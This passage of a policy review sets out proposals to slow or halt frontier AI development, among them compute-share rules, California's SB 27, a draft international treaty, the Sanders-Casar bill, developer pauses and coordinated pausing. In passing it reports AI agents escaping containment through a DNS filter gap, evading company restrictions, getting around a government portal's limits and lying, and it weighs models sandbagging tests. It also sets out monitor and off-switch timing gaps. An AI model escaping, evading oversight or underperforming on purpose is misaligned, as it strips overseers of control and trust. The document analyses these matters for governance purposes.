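| Only models at least nine months old may help with AI research | Continues, new models included | Continues | Continues with older models' help |
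| A ceiling on assessed risk | Continues while assessed risk is under the ceiling | Same condition | Same condition |

A company that used all its computing power to serve customers would have none left for training, so requiring this would amount to a pause. The regulator would measure only the share of a company's computing power that answers outside requests. Auditors with extensive internal access would check that this work is for outsiders, though the authors think interviews with whistleblowers might be enough if the penalties were harsh.

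A company could cheat by having an outside firm run its model, grade the output and send it back as training data. It could also save customers' conversations and train on them later. The proposal would therefore forbid companies to buy AI-generated data or train on customer data. Engineers could still find ways to run existing models with less computing power, which would leave more for later. The proposal presents the rule as a stopgap that the government could impose with almost no preparation.

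The 70% and 25% minimums would let some training continue. A 10²⁵ FLOP training run takes ten thousand chips about a month. A company that could use only 5% of those chips would need about 19 months, but a company with a million of the same chips could do the run on 5% of them in six days. A fixed percentage therefore restricts training less as companies buy more chips. Under the proposal, the government would measure what the models can do, perhaps with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score, and adjust the percentages accordingly.

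Auditors would check the customers' share as before. The safety share is harder to check, because much research improves safety and capability together and the company knows far more about it than the regulator does. The proposal would therefore require companies to publish the research, so that a company that did capability research with its safety compute would bear the whole cost and share the results with every rival. But a company won't want to run safety experiments on its best secret methods if it has to publish the code, so the research may be less relevant to the systems that matter. The proposal would set the minimum safety share at about 5% at first, exempt some code that reveals a model's design from publication, and raise the minimum only if the arrangement produced useful safety work.

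Companies could also train their models to do badly on the government's tests to keep the limits loose. The authors expect auditors to catch this by training a copy of the model on AI research tasks, which should reveal any hidden ability, and by having AI auditors search the company's research for signs of cheating.

The nine-month rule is a longer version of Amodei's waiting period. A company that finishes a model in January can sell it at once, but its researchers cannot use it to build a successor until October, when the model is nine months old. Without the rule, if self-improvement were fast enough, models might build their successors every few weeks. With it, each generation would take at least nine months, so the rule would slow development only a little if self-improvement is slow and a great deal if it is fast. Proponents argue that sceptics of rapid self-improvement should therefore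 find it easy to accept. The rule would also give the public access to a new model before the company uses it to build a successor.

To enforce the rule, auditors would have to decide whether a model's work counts as AI research. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, and someone would have to separate the code for ordinary software from the code for the next model. Exceptions for testing, safety research and monitoring would be sensible, but they would give companies more ways to mislabel prohibited work. The proposal would drop the exceptions if they made cheating too easy.

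All three of these rules limit a proxy for danger, whereas the ceiling on assessed risk is meant to limit the danger itself. Several independent assessors with employee-level access would each estimate the chance that a company's work over the coming period causes an irreversible catastrophe, and the regulator would take a weighted average of their estimates. A company that found a safer way to build its models could go faster. A company that caught a model trying to pass its own goals to its successor would have a reason to withdraw that model.

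The authors think this would be the best system if governments ran it well, but also the easiest to corrupt. Companies would press the assessors for low estimates, and nobody could prove that a judgement was biased. A hostile government could also use that vagueness to punish a company it disliked, which would be harder under a rule based on a percentage of compute. Estimates for the near future would also give companies little reason to pay for safety research that takes years.

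The example assumes that full-speed development from AI that automates all coding to AI that outperforms top human experts would take 18 months and carry a 75% chance of an AI takeover. The hope is that a ceiling could lower that chance to about 40%, which is given as roughly 1% a month for each of three companies. If a disaster at any one company is enough, and the monthly risks are independent, the total is 1 − 0.99⁵¹, or 40%, over 17 months, but 42% over the full 18 months.

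But the process takes a year and a half at full speed. If pacing stretched it by another year, the combined risk from three companies at 1% a month each would reach about 60%. Holding it to 40% over those 30 months would require a monthly ceiling of a little under 0.6% per company. The example works as written only if the rule makes companies safer without slowing them down. The paper acknowledges that even 1% is "enormously high", and compares it with the FAA's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours.

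The projected effects come from the group's own forecasting model and its members' judgement. In the model, the 70% and 25% minimums start once AI fully automates software engineering, and published safety work helps capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would. On those assumptions, most of the extra time comes while AI is still relatively weak. The nine-month rule slows development less at that stage and more later, when the group thinks time is most valuable because the danger is greater and AI can help more with safety research.

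They estimate that the US acting alone could gain at most a year or so before China caught up, while an international agreement might gain years or even decades. Nobody has been able to test the model against a real slowdown of this kind because none has happened. Its users' median dates for fully automated coding range from 2027 to 2030, and they disagree about whether aggressive pacing would already be worthwhile.

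### California's SB 27

On 7 December, the first day California's legislators could act on the governor's recommendations, State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that Becker argued "the race dynamic is fueling nonstop acceleration that is eclipsing safety checks". Another bill introduced that day, SB 11, would impose an outright moratorium.

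*Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes two mechanisms, both starting on 1 April 2027. One caps the percentage of its compute that a company may use for frontier research and development, including training, experiments and running AI agents. The AI Futures minimums instead set a floor for all other uses of compute.

The other is a delay. For a set period after the last change to a new model's weights, the company may train the model further, evaluate it, sell access to it and use it for safety and security. The company may not use the model to automate frontier research, or use its output to materially improve how the company designs or trains frontier models. Any further change to the weights would restart the period.

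The bill leaves both numbers blank, so nobody can yet tell how much it would slow developers. It applies to developers that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past 12 months, including compute and pay, and have trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The delay covers only models above that compute threshold.

From July 2027, the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which normally handles disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes, could impose further limits on research compute or internal use and require that a minimum share go to reducing risk. It would first have to make formal findings and consider less burdensome options, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. Supporters of pacing want limits that can be tightened gradually in this way.

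Lifland and colleagues, who write for the AI Futures Project, think the bill might gain "quite optimistically, a year or so". They advised the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's co-sponsors, and are still in talks with it, so their criticisms carry more weight than those of a neutral reviewer would. The most serious is that a company could do its research with a new model trained with slightly less than 10²⁵ FLOP. Methods improve so quickly that such a model can probably beat the older, larger ones that would still be available during the delay, so they want the exemption for models below this threshold removed or rewritten. A company could also let a start-up use its newest model for the research and then find a way to get the results back.

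Companies would publish monthly reports on how they divide their compute, but independent verification would not begin until October 2028, 18 months after the cap. Until then the regulator would have no power to audit them. Each company could also choose whichever method of counting operations made its research share look smallest. Only the attorney general could seek penalties, of up to $1 million per violation per day or a percentage of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. The bill leaves that percentage blank too. A company that spends $1 billion a year on research spends about $2.7 million a day, so the fixed amount alone would not deter it.

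The authors also fear that April is too late. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, puts his median date for a superhuman AI researcher at May 2027.

Supporters of pacing have mostly welcomed the bill despite these faults. Soares, who had found the July petition too soft, said he was heartened by it. Mowshowitz (2026) endorsed it in *RTFB*, though he wrote that a year earlier he would not have, for fear that officials would apply such a bill badly or too aggressively. An OpenAI researcher who writes as Roon, and who had signed the petition, had doubts about limiting research to a fraction of compute but liked other parts of the bill.

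Congress could block SB 27 before anyone learned whether it worked. A bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, would override state laws on the development of AI models for three years, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules*. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. If Congress passed the draft as written in 2027, California might be unable to enforce the cap or the delay until 2030.

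## The case for an internationally verified halt

A law like SB 27 binds only the companies that one government can reach. The AI Futures Project expected a slowdown across the whole United States to gain at most a year or so before China caught up. Advocates of an international halt think that is far too little. They want every country to stop building more capable general-purpose AI until somebody can show that it is safe, which they think could take decades.

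The most detailed plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares works. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty with a commentary on each article. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development.

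### Why proponents want to stop and not just slow down

The argument has three premises: developers are likely to lose control of superintelligence, no existing safety method would prevent this, and a single country or company that continued development could undo everyone else's restraint.

Training is automatic, so engineers cannot set a model's goals by hand or reliably read them from the weights. The worry about control is that a superhuman system with the wrong goals might kill people to stop them from building competitors, or as a side effect of pursuing something else. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction if AI came to outperform humans at every task. Scher and colleagues expect much worse odds, but they argue that governments should not accept even a 10% chance, since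 governments regulate nuclear power and other industries to prevent far smaller risks.

Events since then have helped their case. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, describes an incident that became known in July 2026, in which more than 1,000 OpenAI agents reached the internet on their own, exchanged tens of thousands of messages and worked together to get around the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. The incident is strong evidence that a developer can temporarily lose control of today's agents, but weaker evidence that it can lose control permanently, because OpenAI eventually found out.

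Scher and colleagues point out that developers still cannot stop users from persuading models to give forbidden answers, or stop models from cheating on tasks and lying. Controlling a system much cleverer than its makers should be harder. Some companies hope AI will do the necessary safety research. Scher and colleagues reply that a system weak enough to be safe may be unable to solve the problem, and a stronger one may not be trustworthy. They concede that this plan might work if companies were far more careful than they are now, but call it an "irresponsible gamble".

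They also estimate that a US pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If the United States and China paused together but let everyone else continue, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years. Some laboratory heads say their support for a pause depends on what others do. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, cites Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who said he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries had paused too.

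The case for a halt depends most on the claim that no safety method is in sight. Amodei accepts much of the rest of the argument. Scher and colleagues quote his estimate of a 10–25% chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe, and he has said that a pause would have to include China. He still opposes a halt because he believes that companies can build AI safely. If he is right, pacing is enough, but it would only postpone the disaster if the research will take decades. The case for a halt also depends on the problem being soluble eventually, since otherwise the halt would either last for ever or end with the danger unchanged.

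### What the draft treaty would stop

The draft treaty would ban building a superintelligence, which it defines as an AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Because nobody can tell before training whether an AI will meet that definition, the treaty limits training compute and presumes that anyone who exceeds the limits without permission is trying to build a superintelligence.

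| Training | Compute | What applies |
|---|---|---|
| A new model | Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval |
| A new model | 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Report in advance, approval by inspectors, approved techniques only, monitoring |
| A new model | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, unless the treaty's technical body grants an exception |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty | Above 10²³ FLOP | Banned, with the same possibility of an exception |

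The treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations is a tenth of the level at which EU law presumes systemic risk, and ten thousand data-centre chips can reach it in about three days. Between 50 and 100 models had already passed it by the middle of 2025. People could keep using those models, because the treaty mainly restricts training and research. A separate limit of 10²³ operations is meant to stop developers from substantially improving them, which matters most for models whose weights anyone can download.

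In the middle band, a developer would have to hand over its training code and give inspectors supervised access to its data. An American and a Chinese inspector, both on-site, would each have to approve the run in writing. An inspector from either country could therefore block a medium-sized training run in the other, whether in California or Hangzhou. The technical body could order a pause if a model showed worrying abilities during training. It could also permit larger runs for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and similar purposes.

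Limits on compute would not be enough by themselves, because better methods let developers reach the same ability with less compute. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after a little over four years, a training run of 10²² FLOP, which nobody would have to report, could produce a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today. A single invention can also reduce the compute needed suddenly. The transformer, the design behind current language models, cut it by an estimated factor of seven.

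The treaty would therefore restrict research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as work on better AI chips and on training across many scattered sites. Some of this research could continue under monitoring. States would have to prevent the rest, and could not fund, host, publish or teach it. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain unrestricted. The authors admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". Their main precedent is a 1946 American law that makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment it exists, even when a private citizen works it out. US courts have never settled whether that law is compatible with freedom of speech. Extending the principle to AI would affect many more people. About 70,000 attend the leading conferences, though the authors think only hundreds are critical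 to frontier development.

The draft's approach to existing models is out of date. Written in August 2025, it restricted training but let existing models run, on the judgment that they could not obviously do much to speed up the creation of superintelligence. It also warned that once a model could automate much of AI research, governments would have to control its use as well. Less than a year later, Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code. By the draft's reasoning, a treaty signed now would probably also need to limit how companies use the models they already have. Such limits are more intrusive and harder to check than limits on training.

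### Who would run it, and what would happen to outsiders

A Coalition Technical Body would run the inspections, mainly by tracking AI chips and monitoring what data centres do with them. An Executive Council would sit above it, at first with only the United States and China as members, each with a veto. The technical body's director-general could change a training limit at once if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

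States that stayed outside the agreement would struggle to buy AI chips or the machines that make them, because members would normally refuse to sell. Members could also impose sanctions and visa bans, and might later stop outsiders from renting chips over the internet. States would also have a reason to join because members could keep their chips, under supervision, and continue to run existing AI services.

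If a non-member tried to build a superintelligence anyway, members could use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the project, which could include sabotage or a military attack. The authors consider a single superintelligence in the hands of a non-member about as dangerous as large-scale nuclear war. They note that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, one of their models, did not stop India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea from acquiring weapons. The world has survived those four failures, but if the authors are right about the danger, it would not survive one failure of the AI treaty. Members would therefore have to be willing to use force, perhaps against a country with nuclear weapons, and the agreement could start a war. Anyone who thinks the risk from AI is much lower than the authors do has good reason to reject that trade-off.

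Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to sign soon. They propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding the restrictions as political support grows.

### The Compute Pause Button

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes the system that a halt on training would need, which it calls a Compute Pause Button. Governments would have to do most of the work before anyone could use it.

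The design has three parts. Technical controls in the hardware would cap the number of operations, disable chips that lack a current licence, or limit how chips connect to one another. Traceability means following chips from the factory to the customer through a global register, with sellers checking buyers' identities as banks do. Regulatory authority would give the scheme legal force through export controls, licences and limits on chip production. The parts depend on one another. A cap built into new chips would not affect older ones, for example, so officials would need the register to find those and a law to make their owners comply.

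If governments pressed the button, three things would happen in order:

1. They would set the rules: how much compute a training run may use, who may use large clusters of chips, and how many chips factories may make and sell.
2. Hardware caps and licences would block prohibited runs, and sellers would turn away unapproved buyers. Regulators would seize illegal chips and fine data centres that broke the rules.
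3. Auditors would examine supply chains and computing logs for violations that the controls had missed. Governments would use the findings to revise the rules, and the cycle would begin again.

The sequence resembles income tax, in which a government defines taxable income, has employers withhold tax from wages, and audits people afterwards. The sequence does not include a decision to let training resume. That decision would presumably be another change to the rules.

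The paper mentions two possible limits: 10²⁵ FLOP for a training run and 10²⁰ operations a second for a cluster. A cluster at the speed limit could do 10²⁵ operations in about 28 hours. One a tenth as fast would take under 12 days, and a rule on speed alone would miss it. The paper proposes lowering the limit whenever a new model matches the previous best with less compute.

Much of the hardware for verifying a halt does not exist yet. Scher and colleagues expect chip controls that could withstand a competent government to take another two to five years to develop, so their proposed treaty relies on inspectors in data centres. A halt that began in 2026 would depend almost entirely on laws, records and inspections.

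### The Sanders and Casar bill

In Congress, Sanders and Casar have come closest to this position. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence. On 23 September 2026, the two introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently ban superintelligence and place a temporary pause on advanced AI.

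The ban would apply to any person or organisation that builds or deploys a superintelligence, whereas the AI Kill Switch Act covers only large sellers. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill defines a superintelligence as a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The sponsors' earlier summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar), also included systems that match human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. A prosecutor could have argued that models already on sale met that broader definition.

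The later bill may still affect existing models. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that it would ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the ability to deceive humans or to modify their own functions. Stan describes self-modification only as a warning sign that the new regulator would watch for. The difference matters because current models sometimes deceive users, so a ban on any system capable of deception could remove them from the market.

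The pause would begin at once and cover work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, ten times the limit in the draft treaty. It would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would also have to submit plans before developing a model and get approval before releasing it. People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty", which normally means forced dissolution.

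This exit condition depends on what the government does and doesn't require anyone to show that advanced AI is safe. An administration could shorten the pause by hiring quickly and writing weak rules, or prolong it by leaving posts empty. The permanent ban would remain in either case, so the bill relies on the department to recognise a superintelligence before a company finishes building it.

The pause would also start in the United States alone. The bill would require the new department to work with the State Department on international agreements, but the pause would not wait for them. Casar acknowledged that some people object to this, and replied that no other industry runs on voluntary commitments. That is a fair answer to companies that want to regulate themselves, but it does not address foreign rivals. If Scher and colleagues are right about the six months, the government would have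 about that long to set up the department and write its rules before a Chinese company caught up.

Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that employees of several AI companies endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI. The Alliance for Secure AI, which also wants limits on the technology, praised the sponsors but preferred "a more measured approach". Cappelletti considered the bill unlikely to pass the Republican Congress. Its sponsors would have to reintroduce it after the new Congress meets in January. Trump, who told the United Nations in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, could also veto it.

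### Whether a halt would ever end

Critics fear that an open-ended halt would become permanent, and the draft treaty has no end date. Its drafters suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once safety researchers had been solving problems for years and experts agreed that the methods worked. They would also want strong controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored project to develop AI from then on. World leaders might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power, problems that no country has permanently solved.

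Some of these conditions may be impossible to meet while the halt lasts. Scher and colleagues expect the hardest safety problems to appear only in very capable systems, which nobody would be allowed to build. Researchers could have an excellent record on weaker models and still not convince anyone that their methods would work on a superintelligence. Politics would also make the halt harder to end, because either the United States or China could veto a higher training limit. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970 for an initial 25 years, and its members extended it indefinitely in 1995.

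Proponents reply that nobody knows how long the safety research will take, so governments should prepare for a long halt and shorten it if the work goes well. They accept that a pause of perhaps five years might reduce the risk substantially, but say it might also end before the problem is solved. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that an overly long halt would deprive the world of medical and economic benefits, but governments could still end it, whereas they could not reverse an extinction. During the halt, researchers could still study existing large models, and the technical body could approve larger training runs for safety evaluations.

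The authors are more worried that the treaty would collapse. A government that suspected a secret foreign project might decide to build a superintelligence first. The draft allows for members leaving and would let the council limit chip production so that a departing state could not immediately race ahead.

The reply makes a permanent halt look less likely, but somebody would still eventually have to approve a model more capable than any that researchers had tested, using evidence from weaker ones. A treaty could at least settle in advance who makes that decision and what evidence they need, or it could expire after a fixed term unless its members renewed it. With a fixed term, governments that wanted to continue the halt would have to argue for it again, and a refusal by Washington or Beijing could end it before the research was finished.

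## The case for leaving the decision to developers

A developer can pause its own work without waiting for the United States and China to agree on a treaty, or for an official to learn that something has gone wrong and order a shutdown. Its staff see the alerts first and can stop a training run the same day. When an OpenAI model got out of a closed training environment in September 2026, the company's monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes. The AI Kill Switch Act would give a company 15 days to report an incident, so officials could learn of one long after the developer did.

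Some of the evidence for a pause exists only inside the company developing the model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a limited internal trial in which a model built for long tasks failed in ways the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests, added monitoring that follows a task from start to finish, and then restored limited access. A regulator probably could not have known enough to order that pause.

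The case for leaving the decision to developers is mostly about the period before government rules exist. Hardly anyone argues that developers should hold this power permanently, and both OpenAI and Anthropic want government rules of some kind. But Congress has passed no such rules, and Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that President Trump said in September the country would not be "putting on brakes". Until that changes, an emergency halt to training in the United States will probably have to come from the company doing the training.

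### OpenAI's August pause

OpenAI has twice used its power to pause. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, attributes the first pause to the Hugging Face breach and to early evidence that Astra, an upcoming model, might have reached the "Critical" level of cyberattack ability, the highest in the company's safety rules.

Immediately after the breach, OpenAI stopped running frontier models on its research machines wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the scores it receives, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The announcement doesn't mention a halt to pre-training or give dates for the two-week pause.

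Engineers used the time to isolate the programs that models write and run, disconnect more research machines from the internet, and extend the monitoring. Detectors now inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each fragment of text, and pass anything suspicious to AI investigators. The system is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. Staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the work, so a model could misbehave for an hour even if everyone follows the procedure.

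The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the inference it covers. Part of it relies on the model's written reasoning, but Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that such reasoning does not always reflect what a model is trying to do. OpenAI said it knew of this risk and had designed its training to reduce it.

OpenAI's pause stopped more work than "two weeks" suggests. When the company announced the pause, its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold, and many Astra jobs were waiting to move to more secure machines, with safety research due to move first.

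Anthropic did not join OpenAI's pause. It argued that its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that Anthropic cited a 186-page risk report. Yet by late September Anthropic had stopped non-essential training, frozen the set-up of some reinforcement-learning environments and moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报. It had found three escapes in a review of more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs. The two companies had similar problems within weeks of each other, and each decided for itself how much work to stop.

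### OpenAI's September pause

The second pause began with a training task on 20 September. OpenAI had given a research model a stored copy of the web so it could practise searching offline. The model found a gap in the filter on the Domain Name System, the internet's address book, and used it to ask a public chatbot for help. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a person acknowledged the alert three minutes after it went off. The automatic shutdown then failed, and someone ended the run by hand about two and a half hours later.

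OpenAI ended that run and later paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any inference in which they used tools. It would resume this work only after staff confirmed that the gap was closed and testers attacked the system again, according to the company's incident report, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI would never resume the run in which the model escaped. It planned to start a new one with more training against escapes, because the original run had already penalised them and the model had escaped anyway. ChatGPT and OpenAI's paid service for software developers continued as usual.

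OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October. The company announced the wider halt only on 25 September, and its incident report places that decision after the first run had ended, so most of the work probably stopped for less than eleven days. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the containment. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the pause, says that no frontier reinforcement-learning run should continue without structured safety documents. Ideally these would amount to a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument that aviation and nuclear power require, though OpenAI calls that standard an "aspirational north star".

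OpenAI also built a better off switch, described in *Control Room*. It is a central system, connected to every inference job on the company's research machines, that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. If the system itself goes down, the models' output stops too, which is how an emergency off switch should fail.

The 35 seconds start only when somebody decides to use the switch. In September, a working switch could have ended the run in under 20 minutes instead of about two and three-quarter hours if the person who saw the alert had acted at once, but it would not have affected the first 15 minutes. The description covers only research machines, so it doesn't show how fast OpenAI could withdraw a model that millions of customers are using.

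### What outsiders could confirm

Outsiders could confirm very little about either pause. Customers could see that ChatGPT still worked, but they could learn nothing about training from that. OpenAI chose when to stop, which models counted as its most capable, and whether it had met its own conditions for starting again. Embedded evaluators might be able to check these decisions in future.

The company's account is believable in what it covers, since a firm concerned only with its image would have left out the failed shutdown. But OpenAI has been slow to tell the people affected. One of its agents got around restrictions on an Australian Medicare statistics portal in June, and the authorities didn't hear about it until September. Transluce, an independent AI evaluator, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried to hack a US Department of Education website. OpenAI has not confirmed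 this, and the department found no evidence of any effect on its site. Outsiders can sometimes notice an agent attacking their own systems, but they would see no such sign of a training run that quietly continued during a pause.

### What the companies have promised

Most leading developers have published a safety framework that sets out how they will look for dangerous abilities and what they will do if they find them. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, these frameworks commonly include conditions for halting development, though the conditions are mostly loose. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%.

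Most of the frameworks use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for drastic steps such as a pause, and leave unclear who makes the final decision. Several also measure risk relative to competitors, so standards could fall across the industry without any company breaking its commitments. Some commitments had weakened between versions with no clear explanation. The scores rate what companies have written, which does not always predict what they will do.

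Developers' own frameworks carry some legal weight. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that nobody yet knows what would count as a violation. The law may also encourage companies to write vague commitments, since a promise only to consider something is hard to break.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the Critical level, whether or not the company plans to release it. This most naturally means that training must wait until the safeguards exist. An internal advisory group makes recommendations, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees their decisions. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the document.

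From 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. The third version, from February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. The policy's reasoning is that if one developer stops while the rest carry on, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace and the world may be less safe. Anthropic kept a narrower commitment to delay development if it leads the field and thinks the risk of catastrophe is significant, so the commitment apparently wouldn't apply if Anthropic were a close second.

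The argument is reasonable, but every leading company can make it at the same time. If each will pause only when the others do, someone has to coordinate the pause.

### Four ways for developers to pause together

In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett (2023) worked out how developers might pause together. When a model fails an evaluation because it has a sufficiently dangerous ability, its developer and that developer's rivals all suspend related work until they have dealt with the problem. Alaga and Schuett cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that laboratories should pause after such a discovery. They describe four versions of the scheme, ranging from public pressure to a legal duty.

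| Version | How rivals find out | Who enforces the pause | Who decides when work resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | The developer publishes its test results | Nobody; developers face public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer for itself |
| Pausing agreement | The developer tells them | The other developers, through penalties in a contract | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | A shared auditor tells them | The auditor | The auditor |
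| Required pausing | A regulator tells them | The regulator, with fines | The regulator, on the auditor's advice |

According to the paper, the mutual auditor comes closest to being both useful and achievable. Suppose four companies sign contracts with one auditor, which finds that an unreleased model can break into a well-defended network without help. The auditor informs all four companies. The model's developer stops training it, isolates it and tightens security against theft. All four stop developing and releasing similar models, restrict customers' access to similar models already on sale, and hold back related research papers. The paper is less definite about whether the research itself should stop. Chips need not sit idle, because a developer can plan other projects to run during the pause.

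The developer and the auditor then try to find out why the model failed. The developer retrains it, or limits who may use it and for what. Before work resumes, the model might have to pass a harder and more varied set of tests than the one it failed, since barely passing would be weak grounds for restarting an industry. The auditor then gives permission, and all four companies go back to work.

The proposed pause is broader than a kill switch because it stops training as well as use. It is much narrower than the 2023 moratorium because it starts only after a specific finding and exempts dissimilar models. But the proposal leaves two decisive questions to later research: how dangerous a result has to be, and which models count as "similar".

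The Astra case shows how much depends on which models count as similar. Pauses were voluntary in August 2026, and OpenAI paused while Anthropic did not. A shared auditor would have had to decide whether Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which could also find and exploit software flaws, was similar enough to Astra to stop too. If "similar" means any frontier model with strong hacking skills, a single failure could halt every leading company. If it means the same design and training data, the developer that honestly reported the problem loses ground while its rivals carry on.

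Companies might also be reluctant to give one auditor the power to cost them billions of dollars. Using several auditors would spread that power, but a company that was behind might then try to trigger a pause to catch up. Under a pausing agreement, a company could pay the penalty and keep training.

OpenAI has recently proposed a similar approach. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the company's post, developers would agree on thresholds for how far AI may exceed human abilities and would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before crossing each one. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI has not said where the threshold should be or what would count as passing.

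### Why antitrust law gets in the way

A company can slow down on its own without breaking competition law, but rivals that agree to slow down together may break it. US law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and customers are paying for products that improve. The companies could not easily defend a joint pause by arguing that competition is dangerous. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978, when an engineers' society said it had banned competitive bidding to protect public safety. The companies would instead need to argue that the pause would improve competition or products, which is a harder case to make.

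Four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini have already sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google, accusing them on 18 September 2026 of making an illegal pact (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Their main evidence is that Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed with Amodei's essay on the day he published it. That looks like weak evidence of a contract, and no company had promised the others a particular delay. A signed agreement to pause would give future plaintiffs much stronger evidence.

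Alaga and Schuett, who say they are not antitrust experts, suggest that companies could avoid the antitrust problem by each signing separately with an auditor or an industry body. This may not be enough, because courts have treated parallel contracts with a middleman as a conspiracy among rivals when each signed on the understanding that the others would, and a coordinated pause depends on that understanding.

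Developers can warn each other about threats more easily than they can agree to pause together. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three companies already use the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to share information about attempts to train rival models on their models' outputs. But the Justice Department's acting antitrust chief said that month that he did not want companies "running afoul of information-sharing and collaboration", according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

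Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to start building confidence in its safety. Companies later sought a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, which the administration dismissed as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Senator Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. On the other side of politics, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. The suspicion is reasonable, because a pause that froze the current ranking would benefit whichever company was leading.

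Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room to coordinate under existing law than this dispute suggests. For example, they can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan. A favourable answer would not stop private plaintiffs, such as the four subscribers, from suing.

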